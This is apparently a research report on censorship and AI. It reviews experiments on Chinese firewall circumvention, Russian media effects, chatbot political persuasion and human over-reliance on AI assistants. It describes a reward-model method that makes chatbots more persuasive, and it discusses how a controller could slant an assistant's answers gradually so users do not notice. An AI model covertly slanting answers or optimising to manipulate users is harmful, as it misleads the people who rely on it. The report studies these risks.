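Fear is a poor explanation for the students' lack of interest. They knew the tool logged their browsing, yet 77% of the men and 62% of the women used it at least once to look at pornography. Looking at pornography is less dangerous than reading about politics, but a $2.50 prize would hardly have overcome a serious fear of punishment. Students were also fairly open with the researchers. When asked directly, 69% said they didn't completely trust the central government, and a list experiment like the one used to check Putin's popularity gave almost the same figure.

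The students knew about censorship (fewer than 1% said they hadn't), but they underestimated how much a foreign outlet would add to a story they had already read in a domestic outlet. In this they resembled the citizens in the formal model who allow for only part of the censorship. Students in the combined group raised their estimate after reading the Times, while the control group continued to think that foreign outlets added little. Chen and Yang can't rule out that some students simply got into the habit of reading the Times.

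Friends corrected this mistake only a little. If a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. One obstacle is that the uninformed roommate doesn't know what to ask, so the informed one has to bring up a risky subject. Informed students also tended to assume that everyone else already knew.

Chen and Yang used these results to simulate how many students would know about the Panama Papers under different policies. Giving every student free access raised the share by only 3 percentage points. Adding the encouragement raised it to 98%, and about half of the overall increase in knowledge came from roommates. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang told the American Economic Association. In the experiment, though, telling students where to look had little effect until they were paid to do it.

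The simulation assumes that the government would not respond if whole universities started reading The New York Times. The students also weren't typical of Chinese citizens. They may have been more curious, which would exaggerate the effect, or already better informed, which would reduce it. About a quarter dropped out before the final survey, at similar rates in each group. The finding that free access alone changed little is the most reliable, because it comes from browsing records rather than survey answers.

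### Fear, friction and flooding

*Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (Roberts, 2014) describes three ways to control information. Fear means threatening people with punishment for what they read or write. Friction means making information slower, more expensive or harder to reach. Flooding means publishing so much other material that people are unlikely to come across unwelcome information. Roberts argues that China relies mainly on friction and flooding for ordinary citizens because they are harder to notice.

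To test whether censorship scares people off a subject, Roberts asked 150 students at two Beijing universities to spend five minutes reading blog posts on four subjects, including protests in Hong Kong and protests against chemical plants. For some students, the first post they opened on one subject led to the error page that websites show when a post has been deleted. These students were more likely than the others to choose another post on the same subject next, and more likely to say afterwards that the government should censor less. Roberts had to leave out the most sensitive subjects, on which students might have been more cautious.

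After censors deleted one of their posts, bloggers also kept writing about the same subjects and were no less critical of the government. If visible censorship makes people curious or annoyed, governments have reason to use it sparingly. *Censored* describes a government that directs its threats mainly at journalists, activists and others with a large audience. The Great Firewall also separates sceptical people who use VPNs from the public they would need to reach.

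Google's decline in China shows how friction can work. In 2010, Google stopped filtering its search results there, and the government began slowing its services. About one request in four to Gmail got through. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3% in 2013. Most of the young Gmail users whom Roberts interviewed that summer had moved to Chinese services, and many didn't know the government was causing the delays. A minority knew and kept using Google out of defiance. The delays may not explain the whole fall, since some observers thought the Chinese search engine Baidu was already beating Google.

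Roberts came closer to isolating the effect of censorship by comparing weekdays with weekends, when fewer censors work and posts stay up longer. Between March 2011 and July 2013, 120 Tibetans set themselves on fire in protest, and censors removed around 80% of the social media posts about them. The protests were no more common on one day than another, but those at weekends set off more discussion online. This held after Roberts allowed for the protester's age, whether the protester was a monk, and the time since the previous case. People may also have more time to post at weekends, which would explain some of the difference. Still, in two environmental protests in 2012, cities where censors had removed a larger share of posts one day had fewer new posts the next.

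Flooding is easier to document than its effect on readers is to measure. King, Pan and Roberts (2017, *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*) studied the "50-cent party", Chinese internet users' name for people who write comments for the government. They found nearly 44,000 such posts in the leaked emails of one county's propaganda office, and estimated that the government produces about 450 million a year nationwide (Harvard Magazine, *Fake social media posts aim to distract*). Most of the writers were government employees, and they changed the subject instead of arguing with critics. This shows what the government was trying to do, but the number of posts doesn't measure how many readers were distracted.

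Roberts also looked at 17 provincial newspapers in 2012 and found that phrases printed by more of them appeared more often elsewhere online. This could mean that flooding worked, or that newspapers and bloggers were interested in the same events.

### The day Instagram disappeared

On 29 September 2014, three days after sit-ins began in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram, which mainland users had been able to open freely. In a sample of location-tagged posts, the number of people posting from mainland China each day fell from about 6,400 to 3,400. The block stopped nearly half of them from posting, and the rest must have been using a VPN, because posting from the mainland now required one.

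Many users had only just acquired a VPN. An app called VPN Express rose from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China in one day. Users of one forum were at one point posting several new VPN guides every minute, according to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*.

These users wanted their photographs back, but a VPN also gave them access to every other blocked site. Mainland users created new Twitter accounts at more than six times the usual rate that day. Almost 80% of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers or were about sport or the arts, but by their second day they mentioned Hong Kong politics about as often as other mainland users. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also jumped, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The protests alone don't explain the rush to Twitter, because it began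 with the block and didn't occur in Hong Kong, where the site was open.

Some of the effect lasted. In the week after the Instagram block, about six times as many Chinese-language users joined Twitter as in a normal week. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in July 2017, about three times as many users who had joined that week discussed his death as users who had joined in a normal week. The average newcomer was therefore less political than other users, but so many joined that the political audience still grew. The government made VPNs harder to use over the following months, possibly in response.

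The Beijing students mostly didn't care about their free VPN, while the Instagram users found one themselves. The Instagram users already knew what they had lost, and they lost it all at once. They also had no good Chinese substitute, and the government rarely punished people for using a VPN. Google's users had Baidu, and the government slowed Google for years before fully blocking it in 2014, so they could drift away without ever deciding to. In Stanford REAP's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, Roberts calls sudden, visible censorship the "Achilles heel" of friction, along with crises, when people badly want news. Even some of Chen and Yang's students reacted this way, spending more time reading The Economist when they realised in April 2016 that China had blocked it.

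### What one more channel can change

Knowing more about a government is not the same as voting against it, and the Beijing students had no national election to vote in. Russians did in 1999. NTV was then the only national television channel independent of the government, and it reached about three-quarters of the population. Which places could receive it was largely accidental once researchers had allowed for other differences between them. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, used this to compare results in that year's parliamentary election. They found that access to NTV

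- cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points,
- raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points, and
- lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

These are large effects for one channel, and they also appear in data on individuals. Among people who had told pollsters a month earlier that they would vote the same way, those who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition. The 2009 working paper by Enikolopov and colleagues reports a smaller effect on people who knew more about politics or had other sources of news, and a larger one on pensioners, who watched more television. So the channel mattered most to people who would otherwise have heard only the government's side. The drop in turnout is less encouraging, because some viewers may have learned enough to give up on the government party without finding anyone else they wanted to vote for.

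Zhuravskaya later worked with Sergei Guriev and Nikita Melnikov on a broader comparison, which matched Gallup surveys from 116 countries with the spread of 3G mobile internet between 2008 and 2017. Approval of governments fell on average as coverage grew. The drop occurred only where the internet was uncensored, and it was larger where the government censored newspapers and television. This pattern fits the idea that citizens react to new information rather than to the technology itself.

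Other channels have had weaker or opposite effects. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) studied Ukrainians who could receive Russian television before the 2014 elections. The broadcasts raised the vote for pro-Russian parties overall, but they worked best on people who already leaned towards Russia and backfired to some extent with those who strongly favoured the West.

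Outside media can even help an autocrat. Chen and Yang cite research finding that East Germans who watched West German television became more supportive of the communist regime. The study's title, *Opium for the Masses*, suggests that this happened because the programmes entertained them and made life in East Germany easier to bear. YouTube may have done the same for the students who used their free VPN to watch it. Citizens who get past the firewall to watch videos pose little threat to a government worried about its critics.

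### From websites to assistants

These experiments tested websites and television channels, so they apply to AI assistants only by analogy. An uncensored assistant might inform people better than a free VPN in one way. The Beijing students had to decide to visit a news site, and almost none did, but somebody who asks an assistant whether the local water is safe to drink could learn about a pollution scandal without looking for political news. This works only if the question is close enough to the subject, and a user who has never heard of an event, like the uninformed roommate, can't ask about it.

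Censorship by an AI assistant would be harder to notice than a firewall, because an answer that leaves something out looks like any other answer. A blocked page visibly fails to load, and Roberts's experiment suggests that this makes readers curious. Users can often ask a second assistant for free, but free access to a VPN wasn't enough for the students. They also needed a reason to think that another source would tell them something new, and people who are satisfied with an assistant's answer don't have that reason.

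People learn to allow for bias in a source they know well. Truex mentions an unpublished study of the People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, and believes that its readers recognise the slant and can still learn from it. They have had decades of practice with a paper that openly belongs to the party. It is less obvious whose interests an AI assistant serves, and most of what people ask it has nothing to do with politics.

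The Instagram case suggests that if a company or government shut down a popular assistant overnight, many users would look for a way around the ban. If it instead made the assistant's answers on one political subject slightly vaguer with every update, the change would disrupt few people's habits. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning users to an assistant that stops covering a subject suddenly, stops gradually, or never covers it, and recording who looks elsewhere for the missing information. They would also need a group that receives a small payment to compare the assistant's answers with another source, since payment was what got the students in Beijing reading.

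## What experiments on AI persuasion show

Unlike the students in Beijing, who hardly looked at foreign news until someone paid them to, a person chatting with an AI assistant is already paying attention. Experiments on AI persuasion begin at that point. Typically, a participant rates their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talks to a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rates the statement again. A comparison group skips the conversation or has one about a neutral subject. Most participants belong to online survey panels and are paid to take part.

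### Training and instructions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The average conversation lasted nine minutes and raised agreement with the model's side by about 9 points. Participants could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid, but they continued for seven on average. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message.

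Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Training with ten times as much computing power added 1.6 points, and a hundred times as much would add an estimated 3.2. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, which OpenAI had put through different later training, differed by 3.5 points.

The team also trained models specifically to persuade. It used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a second model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the second model rated highest. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. The same method added only about 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without any company's permission, though it would still have to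 find people willing to talk to it.

Giving a model details about the participant, such as existing views, age and party, increased its persuasive effect by only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. Strategy mattered more. Models moved people by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to offer facts and evidence. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than the basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judgement and exchanges personal stories.

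Elections are a harder test than single policies, because many voters have long-standing party loyalties. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, three of them on national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. It also found that facts were central to persuasion and personalisation was largely unnecessary. One experiment involved about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved potential Trump voters about four times as far as typical advertisements do, according to Particle.news' *Peer-Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Sway Voters More Than Campaign Ads*. The shift was still modest, because typical advertisements have very little effect. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger.

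### Facts by the dozen

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive models made the most factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions.

If persuasion depends on volume, AI should beat even very skilled people, because nobody can type as fast as a model. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) by having leading AI models and several kinds of human persuader argue the same positions in text chats with members of the public. They did not tell participants whether the other party was a person.

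| Persuader | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The lead over the coached debaters comes from a separate round of the experiment, in which AI did slightly better.)

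All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The researchers let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research, and offered a top prize of £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each earlier conversation had changed the other person's view, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about 54% more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

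The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. A debater's typical message had 54 words and took 95 seconds to write, while the AI without these limits produced 294 words in under a second. With the limits, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, and these ratings fell about twice as far as their enjoyment of the conversation.

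This is good evidence that AI's advantage comes from how much it can write. The evidence that the claims themselves are responsible is slightly weaker, because the handicap changed speed, length and the number of claims all at once. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

The experiments don't show why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little persuasive force, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People might also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them. That would be closer to manipulation, since people who noticed they were responding to the number of claims would probably stop trusting it as a sign.

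Some experiments have found no advantage for AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots were no more persuasive than a video of a teacher or real campaign advertisements. In one comparison, the chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay lower college fees. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes another study in which long dialogues and tailored messages did no better than a single basic argument.

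The number of claims each AI made may explain part of this disagreement. The chatbot compared with the teacher had instructions to listen, show compassion and build rapport, and it wrote a median of 258 words per conversation. The AI that beat the debaters wrote more than that in a single message. But the studies also used different models, issues and measures, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

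### What happens to the truth

In the 2025 experiments, an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of the models' 466,769 claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points, and people who started out opposed by 26.5, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

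Lying did not seem to make these models more persuasive. When the team told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. The models more likely made false claims because their accuracy drops when they have to produce many claims.

In the experiments with debaters, participants were bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. People ought to be suspicious of a chatbot's messages because it can produce convincing ones very cheaply, but these participants apparently weren't.

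The same method can also correct false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand showed that conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, in a study that followed participants for two months. A 2026 paper by Costello and others showed that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories. Whether a conversation leaves someone better or worse informed therefore depends largely on what the model's controller wants and how accurate the model's claims are.

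A chatbot that isn't trying to win an argument may inform people without persuading them. A team including the political scientist Semra Sevi gave nearly 2,900 young Americans and others without a party allegiance a chatbot that discussed their own policy priorities. Macdonald (2026) reports that participants learned a lot but were no more likely to adopt a party allegiance.

 (All of them were under 35.)

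### From opinions to actions

Changing a survey answer takes little effort, so *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14,779 British adults would sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants who agreed had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and accept updates from the organisation behind the petition. Among those who talked with a persuasive AI, the share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the comparison group in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second.

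The volume of facts doesn't explain these results. Participants who had instruction-driven, fact-heavy conversations changed their opinions more than others, but they were no more likely to sign. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and combining all the techniques raised it by 23.7.

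One reason may be that the conversations changed opinions and behavior in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Supporters don't need more evidence that they are right, but they may need a push to act.

Across the versions of the conversation that the team tried, the effect on opinions did not correlate with the effect on signing. This finding is tentative because it rests on 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second, and those eight all raised signing by fairly similar amounts, which makes any correlation hard to detect. Still, a ranking of models by how far they change opinions may be a poor guide to which of them can change behaviour.

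Facts about an action can move people to take it. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI explained what a donation would achieve, and people who talked to it gave 21.3 pence more than the comparison group. People who talked to professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity for years, gave 6.6 pence more than the comparison group.

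Signing a petition and giving away part of a small bonus take little effort or money. Neither study tested whether AI could persuade people not to act, though an informational autocrat would often rather keep citizens at home than get them to sign something.

### How much of the effect lasts

A month after the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Chen and colleagues found that more than half of their chatbot's effect remained after five weeks, about the same share as for the teacher's video.

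The longest follow-up found much smaller effects. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people who had talked to AI or human persuaders five to ten months earlier. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A shift of 1.9 points many months after one conversation is still remarkable. But assuming that 40% of an effect remains is reasonable after a month and much too generous after a year.

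People may talk to an assistant every day, so the effect of repeated conversations matters more than the effect of one. Suppose someone has a persuasive conversation once a month, each one shifts their opinion by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift remains by the next. Their opinion would eventually settle at about 6.7 points above where it started just before each conversation and 16.7 points above it just after. This assumes that the twentieth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research. Even for partisan media, which researchers have studied for much longer, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Dynamic Persuasion* that scholars have generally assumed that effects build up.

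### The arithmetic of reach

A persuasive conversation affects a whole population only if many people have it. If it moves opinion by 10 points and 40% of that lasts, each person who had it ends up 4 points from where they started. Average opinion then moves by 0.2 points if 5% of the population has the conversation, and by 2 points if half does. The table also shows the share that remained in the longest follow-up, about 14%.

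| Share of the population that has the conversation | Immediate shift in average opinion | If 40% lasts | If 14% lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.04 points | 0.01 points |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points | 0.07 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 2 points | 0.7 points |

These figures depend on nobody arguing for the other side. If an equally persuasive model reaches just as many people with the opposite message, the two effects roughly cancel out. The figures also depend on ordinary people responding as paid participants do, having only one such conversation each, and not passing on what they heard. A one-point shift on an opinion scale doesn't mean a shift of one percentage point in the vote.

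*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. By this reasoning, a mediocre persuader built into an assistant that half the country uses would have more influence than a highly skilled one in an assistant that few people use.

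Campaigns in 2026 gave some idea of how many people will talk to a chatbot that contacts them uninvited. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, sent AI-powered text messages to more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 of them, or about 1%, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Even if every reply had led to a conversation as persuasive as those in the experiments, the average opinion of the people contacted would have moved by about 0.04 points after a month. Taylor won easily, so the chatbot is very unlikely to have decided the result.

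Another company, Vector Political, said it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, again about 1%. Its partner Marty Santalucia told NPR in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. These figures are consistent if the company counts only the longer exchanges as conversations. They come from a business selling the service, and they measure interest rather than persuasion.

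Chatbots can be useful to a campaign even if they reach few people. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48–74 for each voter it persuaded, including the cost of getting people's attention, compared with $100 for traditional methods. They added that traditional methods were much easier to expand, but that this could change as more people use chatbots.

### Why sceptics expect little

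Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people have greatly overestimated AI's influence on elections. Many commentators predicted that it would disrupt the 2024 elections, but traditional influences, including politicians' willingness to lie, mattered much more. Simon and Altay are doubtful mainly because mass persuasion is difficult with any technology. Voters already have party loyalties, social identities and interests, and most messages never reach them or don't hold their attention.

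Field studies of political campaigning have found little persuasive effect. An analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections, and nine further experiments by the same researchers were consistent with that estimate. In another study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters were shown an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal impact. *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites this study to answer the objection that repetition would produce larger effects.

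Messages that work in surveys can also fail elsewhere. During the 2024 election, a public information campaign in Texas aimed to raise conservative voters' trust in elections. Survey experiments had found large benefits from similar messages, but the campaign did not increase turnout or general confidence, as AAAS's *Public information campaign mostly fails to enhance trust in elections* reports. AI wasn't involved, but experiments on AI persuasion have the same weakness as those survey experiments, because their participants agreed to take part and sat through conversations that most people would probably ignore.

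People might also become harder to persuade as they get used to AI. Knowing that they are talking to a chatbot doesn't seem to help, since Chen and colleagues found that theirs was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be a human or said it was an AI. A warning may help more. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) randomly assigned participants to read a general warning or no warning before a model tried to change their minds, and reports that the warning offered some protection. A company or government that wanted to influence people would rarely give them such a warning.

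The sceptics have strong evidence about elections in which several parties compete for attention, but it applies less well to the situation this report considers. Simon and Altay limit their argument to broadly democratic countries, where each side's messages offset the other's. When one side controls almost everything people hear, a single additional source can matter a great deal, as NTV did in Russia in 1999. Someone who controlled a dominant AI assistant could create similar conditions by removing the opposing messages that offset most campaigns.

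The other reason is that people already bring their questions to an assistant, so it doesn't have to struggle for attention the way political advertising does, which is largely why such advertising fails. However, people who open an assistant for a recipe haven't agreed to a fourteen-minute argument about immigration, the kind of conversation in which AI beat the debaters. A controller would have to slant ordinary answers slightly, and experiments with openly argumentative chatbots don't show how well that would work.

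### The 2026 midterm elections

Campaigns used more AI persuasion in the American midterms of November 2026 than before. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number are experimenting with chatbots that can hold thousands of text conversations a day, including the campaign of a West Virginia Democrat who says he is personally "pretty against AI".

Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that only 8% of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey said they had used a chatbot for information about the election. They also report that people asked for facts much more often than for judgements such as whom to vote for. If that 8% had all talked to a chatbot built to persuade people to support the same party, average opinion would have moved by about 0.3 points after a month.

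*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary analysis by the Algorithms+Elections Project, examines a general-purpose assistant rather than one built to persuade. In the last days before the vote, a team at Princeton had 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races put the same questions to their own accounts, with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned towards the user's own party by roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright.

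The Princeton team measured what ChatGPT wrote, not how people voted. But a slant towards each user's own party would tend to strengthen existing loyalties more than change election results.

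## What studies of reliance on AI show

If people stop judging an assistant's output, or lose the ability to judge it, whoever controls the assistant can influence them without persuading them.

### How many people use assistants

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from the 900 million CTV News reported for late February. Google's Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) specifies that this is a monthly count. Many people use both, so the totals overlap.

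Relatively few people get their news from chatbots. The Reuters Institute's annual survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10%, the University of Oxford reports. Only 1% called chatbots their main source of news, according to The Decoder, though 17% of people aged 18 to 24 used them for news, compared with 5% of the oldest group.

These surveys probably miss much of the reliance that matters because they ask about news, and someone who asks AI whether a landlord can keep a deposit wouldn't call that news. Some people also ask AI about personal decisions. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* describes an app called Moot, in which five AI personas debate a user's life choices and vote on them. We can't tell from the app's existence how many people want an app like this, or from a count of users how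 many check the answers.

### Following wrong advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people notice when an AI assistant is wrong, using questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT if they wished. Hidden instructions made the assistant randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one to each question, with a short explanation. People working alone got 46% right. People with the assistant got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% right when it was wrong.

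Participants consulted the assistant on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Across all the questions where the assistant's answer was wrong, they consulted it and took that answer about 42% of the time. News coverage has claimed that people accept wrong AI answers 80% of the time, but that figure covers only the questions on which participants consulted the assistant.

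People with access to an assistant that was right half the time still got about 51% of the questions right, compared with 46% for people on their own. On these figures, any assistant that was right more than about 36% of the time would have raised scores, and current assistants do far better than that on most everyday questions. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system that is usually better than you can be the best policy. But participants were poor at telling when to stop deferring. Those with the assistant were also more confident than people working alone (77% against 65%), and those who got more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

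Time pressure made little difference. In a second experiment, people with a 30-second limit were right 33% of the time on a question they had to answer alone. Those who used the assistant at least twice were right 71% of the time when it was correct and 12% of the time when it was wrong. In a third experiment, the researchers paid for correct answers and told people after each question how they had done, but people still did worse when the assistant was wrong.

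### Losing the words "I don't know"

People who realise that they don't know something have a reason to look it up elsewhere. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examines whether AI takes that reason away. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose a model and questions for which the advice was almost always wrong.

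In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could ask for AI advice declined 6% of the time. In a repeat with answers prepared in advance, the figures were 44% and 3%. A later experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Confidence averaged 30 without AI and 76 with it. However, people with AI got 10% of the questions right, compared with 28% for people without it.

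When people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, they asked the AI slightly less often and were right slightly more often. In the experiment that reminded them of the stakes before every question, they declined to answer 8% of the time with AI and 41% of the time without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues go too far in arguing that sensible delegation can't explain these results because the advice was wrong. Someone who has found assistants reliable on other subjects has reason to expect a right answer about a film. The model was also weaker than the best ones available, several of which often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how often AI misleads people. They do show that seeing an answer on the screen can make people feel they know something, whether or not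 the answer is correct.

A user whose confidence has risen from 30 to 76 has little reason to consult another source. The Beijing students similarly ignored foreign news they could read for free.

### Taking the assistant away

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. To find out what people lose by doing this, researchers need to remove the tool and test people without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) did this in three randomised trials with 1,222 American adults, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Some participants worked through a set of problems with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, which would give them answers if they asked. Others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

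| Trial | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second trial is more reliable than the first. In the first, the researchers dropped participants who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. This left more weak participants in the AI group and probably exaggerated the gap. In the second trial, the researchers tested everyone before anyone could use the AI, and the difference in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

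How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second trial, 61% said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. But people chose how to use it, so the ones who asked for answers may have been less motivated. The groups had similar scores before the AI was introduced, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

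People are unlikely to have forgotten fractions in fifteen minutes. Those without AI had just practised on 11 problems, while those who asked AI for answers had practised much less. Some may also have resented losing the help, and they had little reason to try hard because their pay didn't depend on their answers. The researchers tested people immediately, so we don't know whether the effect would fade by the next day or build up over months.

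Evidence from schools is closer to real learning. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Hamsa Bastani and others in which nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised maths with or without GPT-4. Students with a standard chatbot did better during practice, but in a later exam without the chatbot they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without GPT-4. A version designed to give hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm. The harm depends partly on how a company designs its assistant, and users who want to finish their homework quickly may prefer one that gives them answers.

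### Doctors and office workers

Relying on AI may keep learners from gaining a skill, and it can also weaken skills that experts already have. The best-known evidence of this in experts comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Krzysztof Budzyń and others (2025). It covers experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

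If AI caused the whole drop, doctors were missing growths in about six of every hundred patients they examined without AI. This result is more worrying than one from a quiz about films because the doctors were trained specialists doing their real job. But nobody assigned patients at random. Doctors may have used AI for patients who were more likely to have growths, which would lower the detection rate among the rest, or they may have been busier in the later period. Liu and colleagues describe the study as correlational.

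Surveys cover more kinds of work but rely on people's own accounts. In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and others asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own skills reported more. Trust in the AI may have made people less careful, or people may have trusted it on easy tasks that needed little thought anyway.

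In a smaller 2026 survey, 299 employees of British organisations that had introduced AI tools answered questions about whether they felt confident after briefly reviewing the AI's output, deferred to it, and had difficulty doing tasks alone. Daily users reported all three most strongly. However, people who find their work difficult may also use AI more, and the survey didn't test anyone's ability, so the results are mainly a reason to run a proper trial.

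### How reliance could feed itself

These findings fit together into a loop, though researchers have measured only the early part of it. An assistant saves people effort, so they practise less. With less practice, they find it harder to tell a good answer from a bad one, so they check less and hand over more to the assistant.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Help saves effort | People with AI solved more practice problems and skipped fewer | Measured |
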